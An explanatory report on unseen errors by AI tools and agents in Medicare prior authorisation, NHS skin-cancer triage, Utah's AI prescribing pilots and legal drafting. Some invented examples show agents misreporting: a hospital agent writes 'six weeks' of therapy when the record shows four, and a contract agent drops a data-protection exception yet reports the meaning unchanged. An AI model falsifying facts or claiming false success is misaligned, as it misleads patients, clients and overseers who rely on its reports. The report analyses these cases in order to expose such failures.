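The court refused requests for financial data on the naviHealth acquisition and for documents on employees' incentives to use the tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered says UnitedHealth must disclose the savings behind the acquisition, which is hard to reconcile with that refusal. The refusal on incentives matters because the 1% target is the best evidence so far that employees had little freedom to depart from the tool's forecast. Over the summer of 2026, the case moved towards class certification, which would extend it to a much larger group of patients. The latest filings are mostly scheduling orders and a new answer from the company. The court has not decided whether the algorithm caused wrongful denials.

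Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Cigna is fighting one over PxDx, a system that, according to the complaint, let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, a doctor approved each denial but could not have examined the case, so the supervision was only nominal.

An insurer that replaced nH Predict with an agent could set the same target and put its employees under the same pressure. But an agent would also write a rationale that cites the patient's records. A reviewer may find this more convincing than a forecast of days alone, even when the agent has misread the record. Checking rationales would also take more work, because someone would have to open each patient's file, whereas an insurer can compare forecasts in bulk with how long patients actually needed care. On the other hand, an agent could read the whole file and ask the hospital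 for a missing form before anyone refuses the request.

### The denials that nobody tested

Appeals are the main public evidence on wrongful denials. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 49.8 million prior-authorisation requests and denied 3.2 million (6.4%) in full or in part, according to KFF, a US health policy research organisation that analysed the insurers' reports to the government. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of these appealed denials. This overturn rate covers only denials that were appealed, though people often quote it as the error rate for all denials.

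Of the 3.2 million denials, about 374,000 (11.7%) were appealed, and about 306,000 of those appeals (81.7%) led to reversals. The known reversals are 9.6% of all denials. About 2.8 million denials (88.3%) were never appealed.

If every reversal corrected an error and every denial the insurer upheld was right, the error rate for all denials is 0.096 + 0.883 × *u*, where *u* is the share of untested denials that were wrong. The appeal figures do not provide a value for *u*.

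| Share of untested denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate for all denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 306,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 590,000 | 18% |
| 50% | 1.7 million | 54% |
| 82%, as among the appealed denials | 2.6 million | 82% |
| All | 3.1 million | 98% |

The top and bottom rows are implausible. Doctors are more likely to appeal if they expect to win, so denials that go unappealed are probably wrong less often than those that are appealed. But doctors also don't appeal some strong cases. *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (Carroll, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which only 20% of physicians said they always appeal. Their reasons for not appealing included a lack of resources and the urgency of the care, as well as the likely outcome.

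Even the 10% in the top row isn't a firm minimum, because a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. If a hospital requests a rehabilitation stay but leaves out the therapist's notes, the insurer may be right to refuse based on the information it has. When the hospital appeals with the notes, the insurer approves the stay, and the case counts as a reversal. The patient has lost days, but the first reviewer, or the software, made no mistake. KFF says some reversals may have this explanation.

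To measure errors without relying on appeals, someone has to draw denials at random and read the files. The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) did this for its 2022 report, using 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the files, and physicians examined the medical records for some of them. The inspectors had 247 cases left after dropping ineligible ones, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*. They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If every week were alike, these insurers would wrongly deny nearly 85,000 requests a year, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*.

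The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be four percentage points higher or lower, and it describes 2019. Still, it is much more informative than any overturn rate. The same inspectors reported that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, just under 6%. If the two years were similar, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrongful denials, even assuming every reversal was justified.

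The inspectors also found denials that the insurer attributed to missing documents even though the records already in the file were sufficient. The overturn rate therefore doesn't show whether the hospital failed to send documents or the insurer failed to read them.

Later figures have the same gap. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). For 2025, insurers had to publish their own figures for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives a 12% denial rate for standard Medicare Advantage requests, and Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* gives a 67% overturn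 rate from the same analysis. The 2025 figures come from a different set of reports, covering the largest insurers, so they don't show that denials rose or that appeals became harder to win.

### Nursing-facility denials

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests to move hospital patients into skilled nursing facilities. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

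By the same calculation, known reversals make up about 17% of nursing-facility denials, and more than four in five denials went untested. The inspectors conclude that some patients did not initially get medically necessary care. This is very likely, but the evidence this time is the overturn rate rather than a physician's review of a random sample.

The figures also don't show what nH Predict did. The Medicare Rights Center cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine patients' care needs, but the inspectors counted refusals to admit patients. Lokken's insurer made a different decision when it stopped paying for care it had been covering. A high overturn rate at naviHealth is equally consistent with a bad algorithm and with badly trained reviewers, the concern the inspectors raise.

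The insurers' association, AHIP, replied that the inspectors gave no reasons for the denials and ignored that reversals often happen because the provider supplies information missing from the first request (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). In the same article, Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, suggests requiring insurers to state a reason for every reversal. That would be an easy way to separate errors from late paperwork, provided that someone checked the reasons.

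Insurers may also reverse a denial for tactical reasons. If an insurer upholds its denial, the appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to grant the ones they receive. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. When an insurer grants nearly every appeal, it can't tell from the results which of its denials were wrong.

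Insurers denied far more requests for long-term care hospitals (65%) and inpatient rehabilitation (54%) than for nursing facilities, but reversed only 36% and 43% of the denials that were appealed. They may have fought these appeals harder because both kinds of care are more expensive, so the lower reversal rates don't show that the nursing facility denials were the worst.

### Why wrong approvals are easier to find

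When an insurer wrongly approves a stay, it pays the hospital's bill. The bill, the payment and the treatment records still exist a year later, and the insurer has a reason to look for them because it lost money. In its reply to the inspectors, AHIP cites an earlier estimate, also from the inspector general, that Medicare paid $5.7 billion for inpatient rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary. Inspectors could produce that estimate because each case had a payment to trace.

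When an insurer wrongly denies a claim, its records may not show the mistake. If a patient is refused a stay in a nursing facility, goes home and falls, the insurer gets no bill from the facility, and any later hospital bill will be for a fracture, with no link to the refused request. If she pays for the facility herself, the insurer won't see that bill at all. The measurement gap is larger here than in the bank's refund case because the insurer's accounts record the harm as a saving. In a KFF survey that Carroll cites, 24% of patients with denied claims said they could not get the recommended care, 24% reported a decline in health and 55% paid more than they had expected. The survey covers both correct and wrong denials.

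An insurer that trains or adjusts its software on its own records will get plenty of feedback about approvals it shouldn't have given and very little about denials. It could end up with a system that is too strict without intending to deny more care.

### WISeR, Medicare's own pilot

In January 2026 the US government introduced AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had previously required prior authorisation for few services. The six-year pilot, WISeR, runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that the Medicare agency, CMS, considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and nerve-stimulator implants. Technology companies use AI to review the requests. CMS says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, and several states now require the same of private insurers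 by law.

Mondaq (2026) reports that the companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied care. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls this a "perverse" incentive. The clinician's review is supposed to guard against it, but how well it does depends on who employs the clinician and how long she spends on each case.

The EFF sued CMS on 25 March 2026 to force the release of records on the design, safeguards and results of the WISeR pilot. It had requested them in January and says it got no answer. The suit is narrower than its publicity suggests, because it doesn't try to stop the pilot.

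The early data come from the EFF's complaint, and CMS has not confirmed them. The EFF alleges that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92% in Medicare Advantage. That is a poor comparison, because Medicare Advantage insurers require approval for hospital stays and chemotherapy as well as for doubtful services, while the Texas programme targets a short list. Traditional Medicare's older prior-authorisation programme also targets a short list, and CMS refused 22.9% of its requests in 2024, according to KFF. An approval rate between 70% and 80% would therefore be normal for such services. A much lower rate would need an explanation, and reviewing a random sample of the denials would explain more than comparing rates.

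### Agents on both sides

Doctors and hospitals can also use agents to request approval. In the NAIC survey, 19 companies selling individual cover said they intended to require doctors and hospitals in their network to use a system with AI. A hospital's agent could then assemble the request from the patient's record, and the insurer's agent could compare it with the coverage criteria.

This could spare patients many of the denials caused by missing paperwork. But suppose the insurer pays for a scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and the patient's record shows four. The hospital's agent, whose goal is to obtain approval, writes "six weeks" in the request, and the insurer's agent approves it because it appears to meet the criterion. Both organisations count this as a success, and only someone who opens the original record can find the error.

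If an agent can draft an appeal in a minute, a lack of resources will no longer keep doctors from appealing, and many more of the 2.8 million untested denials would be reviewed. Doctors would also appeal weaker cases, so the overturn rate would probably fall. An insurer could then cite the lower rate as evidence that its first decisions had improved, even if they were no better than before.

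## What do agents decide about patients before a clinician looks?

Among the best-documented deployments in medicine, the software with the most freedom to act without a clinician is an image algorithm, not an AI agent. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses the algorithm, which can end a patient's urgent cancer referral before a dermatologist has looked at the photographs. Language-model agents have had less freedom. An agent in Utah was built to renew prescriptions on its own, but in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

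Much of this work involves triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage means rating a patient's need as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means the reverse. When software over-triages a patient, a clinician discovers the mistake at the appointment, but an under-triaged patient may not get an appointment where someone could notice it.

### Discharged by letter

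The NHS algorithm is DERM, made by Skin Analytics. NICE, the body that assesses medical technology for the NHS in England, describes it in *The technologies* as a fixed algorithm that analyses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. It is a predictive algorithm, like the insurers' nH Predict.

A family doctor refers the patient as an urgent suspected cancer case. At an imaging clinic, staff take her medical history and photograph the mole through a lens attached to a smartphone. DERM assesses only the pictures, according to Skin Analytics' *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways*. If she mentions that the mole has bled, staff record this in her history, but it doesn't affect DERM's rating. A hospital dermatologist reviews the case if DERM rates the lesion as cancerous or precancerous. If DERM rates it as benign, the patient gets a letter with the result and leaves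 the urgent pathway.

Hospitals can have a health professional check the benign ratings too, which the NHS calls a second read. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London discharges patients with benign ratings without a dermatologist's confirmation, according to Skin Analytics' *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS FT pioneers autonomous AI dermatology*. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says DERM is authorised for use with or without a second read, and that NICE has recommended it for three years of use while hospitals collect more evidence. During that time, patients with black or brown skin get an additional review by a health professional.

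Skin Analytics says it had assessed more than 260,000 NHS patients by December 2025, but that total doesn't show how many were discharged without a second review.

One argument for DERM is that it could shorten the wait to see a dermatologist. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* reports that British dermatologists receive about a million referrals a year, that about 60% of them are urgent, and that only 6% of the urgent ones turn out to be skin cancer. At those rates, about 36,000 people with skin cancer wait alongside 564,000 without it each year. Software that safely removed half of the second group would get the first group seen sooner. NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, estimates the saving at 2,600 dermatologist appointments a year in an average hospital trust.

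The main accuracy figures come from Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2024 analysis for an NHS England programme. It covers 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed in real use, including 835 melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer. About two of every 1,000 lesions that DERM cleared were melanomas, a negative predictive value of 99.8%. The negative predictive value for dermatologists who saw patients in person was 98.9%, according to Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool*.

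These percentages make everyone look good because melanoma is rare. Only about 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas, so a program that called every lesion harmless would score 97.5%. The number of missed melanomas is more informative, but it depends on how many lesions DERM cleared. If it cleared half, an error rate of 0.2% would mean it missed about 34, or 4% of the 835 melanomas. The dermatologists' error rate would mean about 185 missed.

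This comparison is weaker evidence of a large advantage for the software than it seems. Edge Health adjusted for how common melanoma was, but took the dermatologists' results from a review of studies of other patients. The doctors may also have cleared a different share of lesions. And negative predictive value doesn't measure over-triage, since a program could reach 100% by clearing hardly anyone.

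Someone also has to find out whether the cleared lesions were harmless. A biopsy can settle this, but doctors don't usually cut out a mole that looks benign. A second read gives the hospital another opinion on each cleared lesion. If the hospital drops it to save time, a missed melanoma may only be found when the patient comes back months later, perhaps to another hospital. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2026), NICE asks for data from hospitals that use DERM autonomously. The most useful data would match discharged patients with later cancer diagnoses.

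### A prescription renewal, step by step

In January 2026, Utah let Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice by chat and video visits with doctors, start a pilot in which its AI agent renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. Utah waived the rules that would have forbidden this, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

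The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The state later dropped two drugs from the list.

Suppose a patient is running out of apixaban, a blood thinner on the list. She proves her identity online and photographs the bottle. The software checks that the name on the label matches hers and queries Surescripts, an American network for prescription data. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise the agent asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests she was due. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewing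 the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It can't change the dose or start a new drug.

Much of what the agent learns in the interview comes from the patient. If she wrongly says her tests are up to date, or doesn't think to mention the aspirin she buys at the supermarket, the agent may recommend a renewal that a doctor with her full record would have questioned. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists better use of health records among the improvements to the pilot.

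Doctors' groups also object that renewing a prescription can be wrong even when the patient has told the truth. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request may be a chance to spot a worsening condition. A patient who asks for a new asthma inhaler a month early may need a different treatment. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal.

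Doctronic argues in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions with no clinical contact. If so, the agent's interview is an improvement on what patients get now. The company also says that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who can't reach a doctor may stop taking her blood thinner, which can be more dangerous than a careless renewal. But so far the state has only anecdotes about benefits, such as service at night and in several languages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says there is no robust evidence yet.

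### What the doctors' agreement measures

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

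Out of every 100 requests, the agent sent about nine to a doctor unnecessarily, which the reviewers judged to be over-triage. It also recommended six or seven renewals that the first doctor wasn't ready to approve. This is the closest available figure for under-triage, though a doctor who wants a lab result doesn't necessarily think the renewal would have done harm.

The state also reports a higher agreement figure of 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This is the share of all recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors found appropriate. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first doctor approved, and had questioned even one in ten of them, the share approved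 by both doctors would have been close to 80%.

According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other, which is a fair answer to anyone who expects perfect agreement. But the doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors had no particular reason to object, and they could agree with the agent and each other because they all lacked the same fact. Finding such cases would require re-interviewing a sample of patients or comparing their answers with their medical records.

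Doctronic's own physicians supplied the results, which came from a small sample. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Outside specialists also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate abuse. The state's office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Doctronic also cites an earlier study that compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, experts judged the AI's better in 36.1% of cases. In the rest, they judged the clinician's better or neither better. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors, and the company doesn't name the underlying language model in its summary. The study tested a consumer service rather than a hospital's system, and it doesn't report rates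 of under-triage or over-triage.

The state's office had received no reports of serious incidents when it published the status page. But under the agreement, Doctronic has to report a bad outcome only if it "becomes aware" of it. A patient who starts to bleed will go to an emergency department, which has no obvious reason to tell Doctronic. The pilot's benchmarks cover approval rates, doctors' agreement, technical success, escalations, patient satisfaction and speed, but not patients' health. The agreement does provide for an annual review of clinical outcomes, but Doctronic would first have to find out what happened to its patients.

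### From every case to one in ten

Utah plans to reduce supervision in stages. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla Health has a similar schedule for its app, which began issuing first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels in the state on 5 October 2026.

| When doctors review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
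| Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Once a system reaches the second row, its prescriptions become unsupervised decisions. A doctor may still catch a mistake, but the patient may already have taken the drug for several days. In the last row, about nine in ten prescriptions never reach a reviewing doctor. (Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case.)

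Nolla's app scores photographs of the patient's face, a task for a predictive algorithm, and then chooses from eight products. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), to move to the next stage it needs at least 95% agreement with reviewing doctors and no missed "hard stops", meaning patients who should not get the drug at all. Doctronic would meet that agreement threshold with its 97% figure but not with its 91% figure, so the counting method could decide whether a system gains autonomy.

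A hundred patients are also too few to show that an app reliably catches hard stops. Suppose ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have one. An app that misses a quarter of hard stops would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of catching all ten. And even if none of Doctronic's first 250 patients were harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), which would be far too high for a drug that a whole state takes.

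The consequences of a mistake vary widely. Nolla's chief executive argues that its creams carry little risk beyond redness, dryness and peeling, and some are available over the counter. Another pilot, by Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. Its AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. These rules are sensible, but a patient who is becoming manic may feel better than ever and tell the AI so.

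In October the state also approved August AI, which will renew long-term prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which assigns diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and drafts exercise plans for them. In the first phase, clinicians review the output of both before it reaches the patient. The companies need written approval to loosen that supervision, so the state can first demand better evidence than agreement rates.

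### A request closed on time

Clinics can also use agents to sort patients' messages and appointment requests. These agents decide how long a patient waits for a clinician, and a wrong decision can do as much damage as a wrong prescription or discharge.

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes to his hospital's outpatient clinic on Monday morning. He has been short of breath on the stairs since the weekend and his jaw aches, which he blames on a bad tooth. The agent accepts his explanation, rates the request as routine, offers him an appointment in nine days and closes the request two minutes after he sent it. On Wednesday night an ambulance takes him to a different hospital with a heart attack.

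The second hospital records the heart attack. Unless someone matches the two hospitals' records, the first hospital's figures will show only that the agent answered the request well within its target of one working day and that the patient missed his appointment a week later. Even a hospital that treats the heart attack itself can miss the connection if nobody compares its appointment requests with its emergency admissions.

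Suppose the agent sorts 10,000 requests, 200 of them truly urgent.

| | Agent rates it urgent | Agent rates it routine |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 180 | 20 |
| Not urgent | 800 | 9,000 |

Clinicians see all 980 patients in the first column within a day or so. They will soon complain that 82% of them didn't need to come so quickly, and the hospital may adjust the agent to send fewer. The agent's 20 serious errors are in the other column, among 9,020 requests that the hospital has closed. Of the patients it rated routine, 99.8% were routine, the same percentage as DERM's for melanoma, but it missed one urgent case in ten. A reviewer who reads 100 of the routine requests at random has only about a 20% chance of reading any of the 20 errors.

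Following up the patients works better. The hospital can check which of the 9,020 went to any emergency department, were admitted to a hospital or died within, say, a week. Some will have had a problem that no message could have predicted, such as a broken ankle, so a clinician has to read the files of everyone this check finds. But if it finds 150 patients, reading their files should identify most of the 20. Without this step, the hospital can measure over-triage and speed but not under-triage. Like an insurer that hears mainly about its wrong approvals, it may then make its agent too strict about what counts as urgent.

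Agents that telephone patients, such as those of the American company Hippocratic AI, can also make mistakes that the clinic doesn't see. An agent may call a woman three days after an operation, hear that she feels "fine, just a bit warm", and log the call as completed with no concerns. If she has an infection, it will appear in the records of whoever treats it, which may not be the clinic. The clinic therefore can't judge the calls by how many were completed or how pleasant patients found them.

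None of this means that a clinic should go back to its old telephone line, where patients who give up after half an hour on hold get no triage and may not even leave a name. An agent that answers every call at least leaves a transcript that someone can check. Receptionists and nurses also make mistakes, such as taking a heart attack for toothache, so a clinic that wants to know whether the agent is safer should use the same method to follow up patients whom its staff rated routine, ideally before it introduces the agent.

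### Notes that leave something out

When software only drafts a note or a reply, a clinician normally reads and signs it before it takes effect. The State of Utah's slides list automatic note-taking, in which software listens to the consultation and writes it up, as a benefit available now "when done well". It can save doctors time typing. A language model that only writes the note isn't acting as an agent, and the decision formally stays with the doctor.

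Omissions are the hardest errors for a doctor to catch. If the software's note lists a drug the patient has never taken, she may notice while reading it. But if the patient mentioned on his way out that he had stopped taking his blood thinner, and the software left that out, the note still looks complete. She can catch the omission only if she remembers the remark, and after a morning with 20 patients, she may not. It is similarly hard to notice when a draft reply to a patient leaves out a warning to seek urgent care. Experiments have tested how often doctors let faulty drafts through.

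After she signs, the omission becomes part of the medical record. Wider access to records would let a renewal agent check more of what patients tell it, but here the record would support the wrong answer. If the patient later asks for a renewal without mentioning the gap, the agent will find an up-to-date note listing the blood thinner among his current medicines.

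## What can go wrong unseen when agents draft contracts and court filings?

The best-known AI mistake in law is citing a court case that doesn't exist. It is also among the easiest to catch, because anyone can look the case up and the opposing side has good reason to. If an agent leaves an exception out of a contract, the error is harder to notice because the contract still reads smoothly and there is no citation to check. Both sides sign it, and the omission may never matter, or may matter only in a dispute years later.

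### What legal agents do, and who signs

Lawyers use agents to research legal questions, write first drafts and review contracts from the other side. In a review, the agent compares each clause with the company's standard positions, called a playbook. It then redlines the contract, marking every insertion and deletion it proposes. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, calls this way of working "delegate and review".

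Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe how agents went about the legal tasks in Harvey's own test. The agents read the client's files, ran some analysis and wrote a draft. Only in a smaller share of runs did they go back to check and revise it. Those that revised after checking scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, a lot on a test where the best model scored 7.1%. (Some of that gap may exist because better models check more often.)

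A lawyer signs a court filing and answers for it, unless the litigant has no lawyer and signs it instead. Most contracts don't need a lawyer. A sales manager might ask an agent whether a customer's changes to a confidentiality agreement fit her company's playbook, and send the agreement back as soon as the agent approves, without anyone having examined the changes.

A few licensed services use AI to work directly for clients. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield, a firm whose software helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The regulator said that the client must approve each step, that named solicitors remain accountable, and that the system would not propose case law, because language models are unreliable at doing so. The restriction on case law should keep invented cases out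 of Garfield's claims, but it won't stop the software from misreading an invoice. If the resulting claim is £500 too low, the debtor probably won't object, as they would if it were too high.

### 2,334 cases of invented material

A language model can invent a plausible case name, court and year as easily as it can give real ones. These inventions, called hallucinations, became notorious in 2023, when a Manhattan judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up.

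The French researcher Damien Charlotin collects court decisions from around the world about AI hallucinations in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

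The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise, because he finds cases through referrals and searches and can add old ones later. The total for 2026 is also already higher than for 2025, at least in the United States, where Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 cases in Charlotin's database for the first half of the year, against 526 in all of 2025.

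Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, and the ones courts have noticed are surely a small share of the millions of filings they receive. But the database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it leaves out cases where neither the opponent nor the judge checked the citations. It therefore can't show how many invented citations opponents and judges miss. They probably miss more in cases where nobody files a reply.

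The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were false quotations. An invented case can be exposed in a minute, but spotting a misdescribed one requires a careful reading of the judgment. Misdescribed cases could therefore be more common than invented ones in filings and still come second in this count, because it includes only errors that someone noticed.

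A Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, first released in 2024, is the usual reference on legal research tools. They tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that search real legal sources before answering, and found that these still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites this result, but the models tested are now more than two years old, so the figures are out of date. Newer tests mostly grade whole pieces of legal work rather than single answers, and don't provide updated figures.

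### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, apologised to a Manhattan bankruptcy judge for a filing that contained AI hallucinations. The filing misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited one case that didn't exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

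The firm had policies against this. In its letter to the judge, as reported in CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing*, the firm conceded that its lawyers didn't follow them and that a second review also missed the false citations. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side of the case, spotted them. The letter doesn't name the AI program, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an agent or a plain chatbot.

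Sullivan & Cromwell dated its letter 18 April, nine days after the filing. The errors surfaced this quickly, even though two internal checks had failed, because a third party had the skill and motive to examine the filing.

### Errors that help the opponent

An opponent has no motive to point out a mistake that weakens the side that made it. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records, cites research by Harvey on briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments that the client had made in earlier filings. Some also relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

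If an agent's brief makes a needless concession, opposing counsel will quote it in her reply without asking whether it was intended. If the agent drops an argument, the judge may never learn of it, because judges generally decide cases on what the parties put forward. If the client loses, the case will still look properly argued in the file.

Hicks matches each kind of mistake with a check that can catch it. A free lookup tool will expose an invented case, and a commercial database will flag one that a court has overturned. The only check she lists for a needless concession is a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Errors like this will remain as models get better at citations, even if Charlotin's count falls to zero.

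So filings and contracts differ less than the opening comparison suggests. Outsiders find the mistakes that hurt them, in both kinds of document.

### One clause, before and after

In an invented example, a clinic buys record-keeping software for £120,000 a year. The clinic's standard contract limits what the supplier has to pay if something goes wrong:

> The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the Fees paid in the twelve months before the claim. This limit does not apply to a breach of clause 9 (Confidentiality) or clause 11 (Data Protection).

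The clinic's manager asks an agent to shorten the contract without changing its meaning. The agent returns this:

> Except for a breach of clause 9 (Confidentiality), the Supplier's total liability under this Agreement is limited to the Fees paid in the twelve months before the claim.

Two years later a faulty backup destroys the clinic's records, in breach of clause 11, and rebuilding them costs £900,000. Nobody leaked anything, so clause 9 doesn't help. The clinic could have claimed the whole sum under the first version, but the shortened sentence in the second limits its claim to £120,000, leaving it £780,000 worse off.

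The manager read the new clause before she sent it. The grammar was fine, the limit was still a year's fees, and the reference to clause 9 was correct. She remembered that the limit had an exception, and it still had one. Clause 11 still promised to protect her data, in the same words as before. To catch the error, she had to notice that the words "or clause 11 (Data Protection)" were missing from a sentence that was complete without them.

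An altered definition can be even harder to spot. If the agent changes "Fees" on page 2 from everything the clinic pays to the monthly licence charge alone, the liability limit on page 14 shrinks even though its wording stays the same. A lawyer who reads only the liability clause, however carefully, will approve it.

The agent reported in the company's records that it had shortened the contract without changing its meaning, and the supplier signed it. This is a false success, because the old template, which has always been in the clinic's files, shows that the meaning changed.

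### Would anyone else notice?

The strongest objection to the idea that such errors stay hidden is that any word processor can compare two versions of a document and mark every difference. If the manager had compared the draft with the template, the missing words would have shown up as deleted.

That works well when the agent makes small edits. Here the agent rewrote the clause, so the comparison would show most of it struck out and replaced, and the manager would have to compare the two sentences by eye. A comparison also needs an earlier version. If the agent drafts a contract from an email that describes the deal, the exception may never have been in any document.

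The supplier's lawyer also reads the contract, but the change favours his client, so he may miss it or take it for a concession. If the clinic had wrongly removed the limit altogether, he would have objected the same day. Suppose an agent makes ten errors across a batch of contracts, five in favour of each side. If the other side's lawyers find all five that hurt their clients, the remaining five all hurt the company that used the agent.

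Courts can sometimes correct a contract that doesn't record what the parties agreed. The clinic would have to prove what the agreement was, and the supplier could reply that the two sides had agreed to drop the exception. The old template would be weaker evidence for the clinic than an email in which the supplier accepted the template's terms.

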